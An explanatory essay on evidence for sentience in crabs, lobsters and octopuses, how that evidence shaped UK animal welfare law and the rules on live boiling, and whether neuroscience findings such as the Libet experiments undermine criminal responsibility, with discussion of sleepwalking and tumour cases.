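Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds to others, which makes them convenient for testing the fifth criterion. In *Pain experience in hermit crabs?* (2009), Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer left when the shell was a preferred kind. Most shocked crabs stayed in their shells, but when the researchers later offered them a new one, they were more likely than unshocked crabs to move in, and they inspected it for less time first.

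A simple reflex would drive a crab out of a good shell as readily as a bad one, and would probably not affect its later choice of shell. So the crabs' nervous systems combined information about the shock with information about the shell. They may not have felt the shock, since a system could add up the two signals and trigger an exit above some threshold without feeling anything. Birch and colleagues had only medium confidence that hermit crabs and their relatives met this criterion, and low confidence for every other group of decapods.

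The evidence for octopuses is better. Robyn Crook reported in 2021 that octopuses injected with dilute acid later avoided the chamber they were placed in after the injection, even though they had originally preferred it. Those then given a local anaesthetic in another chamber came to prefer that chamber, but uninjured octopuses did not. Nicola Clayton, a psychologist who wrote the foreword to the London report, considers this sort of behaviour convincing on its own. Octopuses are the only group in the report to meet the eighth criterion with high confidence.

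### Could an animal meet the criteria without feeling anything?

Sceptics about pain in fish and invertebrates think an animal could meet the criteria for sentience without being sentient. The seventh criterion, associative learning, is the easiest to attack. In the 1990s, James Grau and colleagues severed rats' spinal cords and found that the part below the cut could still learn to keep a leg raised to avoid a shock. Few people think that a piece of spinal cord feels pain. Clayton also accepts that an animal might manage simple associative learning without sentience.

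Brian Key argued more generally in *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016) that human pain depends on the structure of the cortex, which fish lack. His argument would also exclude crabs and octopuses, whose brains are even less like ours. Birch and colleagues reply that a different structure can do the same job. An octopus's eye is organised very differently from a mammal's, but nobody concludes that octopuses cannot see. This comparison is not decisive, because we can check whether an octopus sees by watching what it does, while the dispute about pain is over whether behaviour is enough evidence.

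Birch and colleagues concede that an animal could conceivably meet any set of criteria without being sentient, and they rely on agreement among several criteria. But their grading rule counts every criterion equally, so an animal could be graded as showing "substantial" evidence of sentience on the first three, which are purely anatomical. Clawed lobsters received that grade for having nociceptors and integrative brain regions and for responding to drugs. This evidence is a good reason to take lobster pain seriously, but it is far from showing that lobsters feel pain.

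### Precaution and its critics

Birch proposes responding to the remaining uncertainty with proportionate precautions, an approach he sets out most fully in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). An animal becomes a "sentience candidate" when there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient and enough evidence to identify what might harm it and what would help. Society should then consider precautions that are acceptable in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than necessary, and consistent with its response to similar risks. Birch would have panels of ordinary citizens judge whether precautions meet these criteria, because scientists have no special authority to decide how much a possible harm to a crab should count against a fisherman's income.

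Britain began protecting the common octopus in experiments in 1993, after the government's advisers said that the evidence was inconclusive but that octopuses should get the benefit of the doubt.

Proportionality gives clear answers when a precaution is easy to take. For example, killing a lobster quickly before cooking it takes a few seconds and might prevent minutes of agony. The answers are much less clear for insect farming, where the probability of sentience may be lower but the number of animals is enormous, and reasonable people could weigh the two very differently.

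Marian Stamp Dawkins, a biologist who helped found the science of animal welfare, thinks it unwise to base animal protection on consciousness. In *Why Animals Matter* (2012), she proposes asking instead whether animals are healthy and have what they want, which researchers can measure without solving the problem of consciousness. In *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes and Aquatic Invertebrates* (2024), Ben Diggles and colleagues doubt that fish and crustaceans feel pain, and they also favour welfare rules based on health and normal functioning.

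These measures help us decide how to keep an animal once we have decided that it matters, but are less useful for deciding which organisms matter. An oak can be healthy or diseased too, and most people who care more about a lobster than an oak do so because the lobster might suffer.

Other critics worry about the research itself, since looking for signs of pain often means shocking or injuring captive animals. They would presume that animals are conscious and put the burden of proof on anyone who denies it. But Birch and colleagues see no reason to assume an animal is sentient if researchers have looked repeatedly and carefully for evidence and found little.

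### The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022

The London report affected British law almost immediately. A bill on animal sentience was already before Parliament, but it covered only vertebrates. The report came out on 19 November 2021, and the House of Lords added cephalopods and decapods at the bill's next stage, on 6 December, according to the environment department's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (Defra, 2022). The bill became law in April 2022.

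The *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* requires the government to maintain an Animal Sentience Committee. The committee may examine any UK government policy, except on matters devolved to Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, and report on whether ministers have given "all due regard" to the policy's possible harm to animals. Ministers must respond to each report in Parliament within three months. They can extend the Act to invertebrates it does not already cover if both Houses approve.

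The Act doesn't ban any practice or create any offence. The committee's recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage, and according to Defra's notes, animal welfare need not take precedence over other considerations. The legal duty therefore closely resembles the third step of the New York Declaration. Ministers may decide that something outweighs the harm to animals, but they have to explain themselves when the committee asks. The committee's reports so far have covered subjects including glue traps, lead ammunition and the Online Safety Act.

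Older laws have more force, but they use different definitions of "animal". In a review dated January 2026, the Animal Sentience Committee called these discrepancies scientifically unjustifiable. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, the main law against cruelty, covers only vertebrates. The law on animal experiments covers vertebrates and cephalopods, so a British scientist needs a licence for a painful procedure on an octopus but not for the same one on a lobster.

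Birch and colleagues recommended in 2021 that the 2006 Act cover both groups. Ministers could extend it by regulation but have not done so. For experiments, the Home Office has chosen to start with voluntary, industry-led standards and consider legal protection for decapods later, as Reynolds (2026) told its scientific advisers in *Regulation of decapods*.

The committee also asked for a clear process for reviewing new evidence. On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals repeated the request in an open letter to ministers, which Veit reproduced. The signatories were thinking mainly of insects, which companies now farm for food and animal feed. Ministers can add insects to the Act, but they have no duty to review the evidence.

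### Boiling lobsters alive

Birch and colleagues advised banning live boiling wherever a more humane method was available, unless the animals were first effectively stunned with electricity. The government initially said that the 2022 Act would change nothing for restaurants or the shellfish industry, according to Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025). The Animal Law Foundation, a charity, threatened to take the government to court.

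The charity's argument relies on an older rule, in regulations from 2015, that forbids anyone in England to cause an animal avoidable pain, distress or suffering when killing it. This part of the regulations covers invertebrates. Boiling can take several minutes to kill a lobster, while a competent person can split one lengthwise in ten seconds or less. If lobsters can suffer, much of the suffering caused by boiling is avoidable, and boiling them alive has been illegal for years.

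The 2022 Act supports the view that the condition is met, though perhaps not conclusively. It defines "animal" for its own purposes, which concern the committee's reports, and a court interpreting the 2015 regulations might want to examine the evidence itself.

The government largely came to share the charity's view. In its *Animal welfare strategy for England*, published on 22 December 2025, it promised guidance on lawful ways of killing decapods, "including by clarifying that live boiling is not an acceptable killing method". The government was stating how it interprets an existing rule, not making a new law, but some of the press reported a new ban. Semafor's headline (2025) was "England will ban boiling lobsters alive", and Restaurant Online's referred to a ruling, though there had been none.

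The guidance has been slow to arrive. In January 2026 the Shellfish Association of Great Britain said that the rule seemed to apply but that nobody had told the trade what it meant in practice (SAGB, 2026). On 31 March a minister, Angela Eagle, said in answer to a parliamentary question that the guidance was "under development" (Parallel Parliament, *Cephalopods and Shellfish*, 2026). It was still only a commitment in July, when the Animal Law Foundation asked the Welsh Government to issue its own guidance under a similar Welsh rule (UK Human Rights Blog, *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law*, 2026).

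Guidance will be harder to apply at home than in a restaurant because the quick methods take skill and electrical stunning requires a special machine. Birch and colleagues therefore recommended ending the sale of live decapods to untrained people. Eagle said in December 2025 that there were no plans to stop live sales to the public, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Shellfish* (2025).

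## Conscious intention and criminal responsibility

Criminal courts need to know what a defendant intended or knew at the time of the crime, but they rarely need a test for consciousness. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans and colleagues predict that as researchers work out how the brain produces voluntary action, it will become harder to say when criminal responsibility applies, if it ever does. They add that courts judge people every day whose brains have been affected by things outside their control.

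How far this prediction holds depends on how much the law relies on conscious intention, and on whether conscious intentions come too late to affect actions.

### The guilty act and the guilty mind

Most serious crimes have two elements. The guilty act (*actus reus*) is the conduct the law forbids, together with any result the crime requires, such as a death. The guilty mind (*mens rea*) is the mental element. It is broader than conscious intent, which is how Cleeremans and colleagues describe it. Most US states recognise four mental states, following the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law.

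The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* illustrates one of them with an activist who blows up a factory that uses child labour, killing the night guard. Small changes to the story give the other three:

- The activist acts with purpose if the aim is to kill the guard.
- The activist acts with knowledge if the aim is only to destroy the factory, but the guard's death is practically certain and the activist is aware of this.
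- The activist is reckless if he or she realises that there is a substantial risk of killing somebody and goes ahead anyway.
- The activist is negligent if the thought of a guard never comes up, though it should have.

The Model Penal Code, as reproduced by UMKC School of Law, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligence requires only that the person should have been aware of such a risk. Punishment for causing a death can therefore vary widely with the person's mental state. *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (Jones, Montague and Yaffe, 2020) reports that in Colorado a knowing killing can bring 16 to 48 years in prison, while a reckless one may bring no prison time.

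Separately, the guilty act must include a voluntary act. Under the Code, reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep do not count as voluntary. Habitual movements do, so a driver who changes gear without thinking acts voluntarily.

### Does the brain settle the act first?

People who think neuroscience undermines responsibility reason roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an act only if a conscious intention produced it.
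2. The brain settles the act before the person has a conscious intention.
3. So people are not responsible for their acts.

Premise 2 comes largely from an experiment that Benjamin Libet and colleagues published in 1983. Volunteers flexed a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face every two and a half seconds. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical brain activity before a self-initiated movement. When the volunteers had not planned ahead, the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but they placed the urge only about 200 milliseconds before it.

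Libet took the 350-millisecond gap to mean that the brain had begun the act unconsciously. But he did not reject free will. As *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* explains, he thought people could still veto the movement once they became aware of the urge.

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Chun Siong Soon and colleagues asked fourteen people in an fMRI scanner to choose freely between a left and a right button. Patterns of activity in the frontal cortex predicted the choice up to ten seconds before people were aware of making it, but the predictions were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska (2012) later ran a similar task and predicted choices about equally well from each person's previous button presses alone. Predictions this weak may reflect a slight lean towards one button, and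 they don't show that the brain had already settled the decision.

Even if the brain activity does come first, premise 2 may not follow. The early activity might cause the intention, which might in turn cause the movement. *The performance of mind* points out that the volunteers had already consciously decided to move at some point when they agreed to take part, so they only had to settle exactly when.

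### Random fluctuations and choices that matter

In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered a different explanation of the readiness potential. Brain activity constantly drifts up and down. They suggested that when somebody has no reason to move at one moment rather than another, the movement starts once a random drift crosses a threshold.

The apparent build-up is then partly a product of how researchers calculate it. They align many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity before it, so they include only activity that ended in a crossing. Measuring the sea just before each wave that came over a harbour wall would also show the water rising, even if the waves were random. On this account the decision comes at the crossing, roughly 150 milliseconds before the movement according to *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*. That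 is close to when people report deciding, which removes most of Libet's gap.

Schurger's group tested the idea by interrupting volunteers with clicks at random moments and asking them to move as soon as they heard one. The fastest responses tended to follow a drift like the early readiness potential, although the volunteers could not have been preparing for unpredictable clicks.

If random drift produces the readiness potential, the potential should be weak or absent when people have a reason for choosing. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) tested this prediction. Liad Mudrik, who co-wrote the 2025 review, was on the team. Eighteen volunteers saw pairs of charities and pressed a key to pick one. In some blocks the choice decided which charity would get $1,000, and in others both would get $500 whichever key the volunteer pressed. The volunteers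 took the $1,000 choices seriously, spending 2.3 seconds on them on average, compared with 1.0 second when the choice made no difference. Their picks matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91% of the time in the $1,000 blocks and 52% of the time in the others.

A clear readiness potential preceded the arbitrary choices, but the researchers found no significant one before the deliberate choices, which had real consequences. The result held when they compared the fastest deliberate choosers with the slowest arbitrary ones, so the longer time that deliberate choices took probably doesn't explain it. The evidence that the potential was completely absent before deliberate choices is only moderate, and 5 of the 18 volunteers showed a significant build-up before them, compared with 14 before arbitrary choices. It seems safer to say that the potential was much weaker before deliberate choices,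 since the build-up was on average about seven times steeper before arbitrary ones.

This is a serious problem for applying Libet's result to crime, since planning a fraud is much more like choosing a charity than like flexing a wrist for no reason. It is less clear whether the result applies to a punch thrown in anger, which is neither arbitrary nor thought through. The experiment also doesn't show that consciousness drives deliberate choices, because an unconscious process might drive them without producing a readiness potential.

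Researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential means. *Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) reports that the early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. This finding fits the random-drift account, but it is also compatible with the view that the brain prepares movements unconsciously.

### Does responsibility require a conscious intention?

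Negligence is a counterexample to premise 1, since the negligent activist never thinks about the guard. But it is a limited one, because the Model Penal Code requires at least recklessness unless a statute specifies otherwise (LawShelf), and a reckless person must be aware of the risk.

Awareness of a risk is different from a conscious urge that sets off a movement. Suppose an activist who plans to blow up a building has known for a week that a guard will be inside. The activist's brain may start preparing the finger movement on the detonator a third of a second before the activist feels the urge to press it, but the activist already knew that the guard would die.

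Stephen Morse, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, rejects premise 1 on more general grounds in work such as *Brain Overclaim Syndrome and Criminal Responsibility* (2006). He argues that the law treats people as able to act for reasons, and excuses them when that ability is badly impaired or when somebody forces them to act. It has never required that their acts be free of prior causes. All behaviour has causes in the brain, so if such causes were an excuse, they would excuse everybody. In *Re: Morse and Retribution*, a critic accepts this argument and adds that laws could not guide people unless the prospect of punishment had some causal effect on them. The critic disagrees with Morse about whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

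In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* (2004), Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen also accept that existing legal doctrine can cope with neuroscience, but they think neuroscience will change the law anyway. They distinguish punishment that aims at good consequences, such as deterrence, from retribution, which aims to give people what they deserve. They believe that support for retribution depends on an intuition that people's choices are free of physical causes, and that vivid explanations from neuroscience will wear this intuition away.

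Greene and Cohen's main example is Mr Puppet, whom scientists design to become a murderer by controlling his genes and upbringing. He is rational and wants to kill, so he meets the usual legal conditions for responsibility, yet most people hesitate to blame him fully. Greene and Cohen argue that ordinary murderers are also products of genes and upbringing, and differ mainly in that nobody designed them. One could reply that we hesitate because of the designers, since it is natural to shift blame to a manipulator. Greene and Cohen may still be right about how public attitudes will change, but that wouldn't show that the change is justified.

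Neil Levy defends a version of premise 1 in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014). He holds that people are directly responsible for an act only if they are conscious of the facts that make it right or wrong. In his view, consciousness makes information available to the rest of the mind, so a person can check a planned act against their values and other commitments. His argument depends on what consciousness does rather than what it feels like, so he doesn't think it matters whether an urge comes before or after a readiness potential. If he is right, negligent people are to blame only when their ignorance results from something they did knowingly, such as skipping a safety briefing.

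### A killing by a sleepwalker

Early on 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, aged 23, drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home in Ontario. He killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and badly injured his father-in-law, then drove to a police station and said he had killed two people. He had been on excellent terms with both, and they were expecting him for supper that day. Five expert witnesses testified that he had been sleepwalking throughout, and the prosecution called nobody to contradict them.

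A jury acquitted Parks of murder, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in *R. v. Parks* (1992). Three of the judges explained that a person in a state of automatism, acting without conscious control, does not meet the requirement of a voluntary act, which is part of the guilty act rather than the guilty mind (mens rea). Once there was enough evidence to raise the issue, the prosecution had to prove that Parks had acted voluntarily.

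On Morse's view, Parks should go free if he was not acting for reasons. But he steered a car for 23 kilometres and found the right house, which at least looks like acting for reasons. It probably does not count as such because nothing else he knew or cared about, such as his affection for his mother-in-law, could influence what he was doing. Levy holds that consciousness makes this influence possible, so the case gives his view some support.

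Greene and Cohen's approach also leads to an acquittal, or at least to no punishment, because the threat of prison cannot deter someone who is asleep. But a court concerned only with consequences might want to supervise Parks afterwards. Two judges wanted the trial court to consider an order to keep the peace, with conditions to protect the public. The majority refused, partly because the experts thought another attack was very unlikely.

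Concern for public safety also affects how courts classify sleepwalking. If a court treats it as a "disease of the mind", the defendant gets an insanity verdict instead of a full acquittal. England's Court of Appeal had done this in *R v Burgess* (1991), the case of a man who attacked a friend in his sleep. The Canadian judges left open that they might do the same on different evidence, and Grant and Spitz complained that the Canadian ruling failed to clarify the test. A better theory of consciousness could help establish whether sleepwalkers are aware of what they do, but choosing between the two verdicts also requires a judgment about risk.

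### Tumours and blame

Cleeremans and colleagues cite Charles Whitman as an example of how lawyers and others have used brain disease to excuse crimes. On 1 August 1966, after killing his wife and mother, Whitman shot dozens of people from a tower at the University of Texas. Police killed him at the scene, so no court considered whether he was responsible. An autopsy found a brain tumour.

The tumour's role is uncertain. The Daily Texan's *Fifty years later brain tumor possible cause* (2016) reprints a September 1966 news story on the findings of the governor's expert committee. The committee thought that the tumour "conceivably could have contributed" to Charles Whitman's loss of control, but that its relationship to the killings could not be "established with clarity". It also described years of personal stress and isolation. The tumour pressed on the amygdala, a region involved in emotion,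 according to Scientific American's *How Responsible are Killers with Brain Damage?*, the review's source for the case.

Even if the tumour did change him, he would still have had mens rea, because he wrote beforehand that he had decided to kill his wife "after much thought". The outcome of a trial would probably have depended on the separate defence of insanity.

A case that Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described in 2003 provides much better evidence that a tumour can change behaviour. At about 40, a man in Virginia with no known history of sexual interest in children began collecting child pornography and made advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him of child molestation. The evening before sentencing he went to hospital with a headache, and doctors found a tumour pressing on his right orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to control impulses. After surgeons removed it,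 the behaviour stopped. About a year later the headaches returned and he began secretly collecting pornography again. *From Neuroscience to Law* recounts that a scan showed the tumour had regrown, and that the symptoms went away again after treatment.

The tumour very probably contributed to the Virginia man's behaviour, but what it changed in him is less certain. *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia* (Joyal, 2023) reviewed 64 cases in which such behaviour followed brain damage or disease, and argued that they look more like a general loss of restraint than a new sexual interest. The Virginia man also propositioned hospital staff, which is consistent with a general loss of restraint. But he had hidden his behaviour because he thought it was unacceptable, and many US states define insanity mainly by whether the defendant could tell right from wrong. Under such a rule, proof that the tumour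 caused the behaviour might not excuse him.

Cases like his are also rare. Scientific American reports that nearly 700,000 people in the United States live with a brain tumour, while there are only dozens of known cases of crime after a brain lesion. It describes a study of 17 such cases, in which the lesions were in different places but all within one connected network. In Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior* (2017), Ryan Darby, one of the researchers, says that we cannot tell from a lesion whether to hold someone legally responsible.

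### Brain evidence at sentencing

Brain evidence can affect a sentence even when it does not affect the verdict. Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012), in *The double-edged sword*, gave 181 US state trial judges a hypothetical case, based on a real one, about a diagnosed psychopath. Some of the judges also read expert testimony about a biological cause of psychopathy. These judges gave an average sentence of 12.83 years, compared with 13.93 years from the others. The share of judges who listed mitigating factors rose from 29.7% to 47.8%, according to the abstract quoted by Bownds (2012) in *The mis-use of Science*.

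This gives some support to Greene and Cohen's prediction that brain explanations will soften attitudes to punishment, but a reduction of 8% is small. The judges still regarded the offender as legally and morally responsible, as Time's *My Brain Made Me Do It* reports. The testimony could also have worked against him, because an offender whose brain makes him violent may seem less blameworthy but more likely to reoffend. Prison both punishes people and keeps them away from others, so the same evidence can be a reason for a shorter sentence and for a longer one. *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* (2019) discusses this double effect.

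### Telling knowledge from recklessness in a scan

Jurors find it hard to tell knowledge from recklessness, and in some experiments people confuse the two about half the time. *Predicting the knowledge-recklessness distinction in the human brain* (Vilares et al., 2017) investigated whether brain activity differs between them. Forty volunteers played a smuggling game during fMRI, each deciding 125 times whether to carry a briefcase across a border. Sometimes there was only one briefcase, which certainly contained contraband, so a volunteer who carried it did so knowingly. At other times there were two to five briefcases and only one contained contraband, so carrying one of them was reckless. The researchers trained a program on data from 39 volunteers and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each volunteer.

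The program identified volunteers' mental state correctly 71% of the time when they learned the risk of a search before seeing the briefcases, but 32.1% of the time, worse than chance, when they saw the briefcases first. Jones and colleagues, who all worked on the experiment, think a difference in brain activity probably exists in both conditions but fMRI failed to detect it when the briefcases came first.

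The program may also have relied partly on differences in what the volunteers saw. Those in the reckless condition saw more briefcases, and one of the areas that helped to identify recklessness was the occipital cortex, which mainly processes vision. Jones and colleagues suggest that its activity may reflect uncertainty instead. If they are right, the experiment supports the legal distinction between knowledge and recklessness, and neuroscience makes responsibility slightly easier to assign in this case.

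The method could not show whether a particular defendant had acted knowingly. Jones and colleagues stress that a scan can detect only a mental state present during the scan, and a defendant would enter the scanner months or years after the crime. The researchers also had to train the program on scans of volunteers whose mental states they already knew, and nobody has such scans for a real killing.

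A tumour or a personality disorder lasts longer than a thought, so one found after a crime may be evidence of the defendant's condition at the time. It might show that he found it hard to control himself, but it could not show whether he knew, for example, that a guard was in the building. Courts have to infer such knowledge from what defendants said and did, such as asking about the guard's shifts or choosing a night when the guard was off duty.
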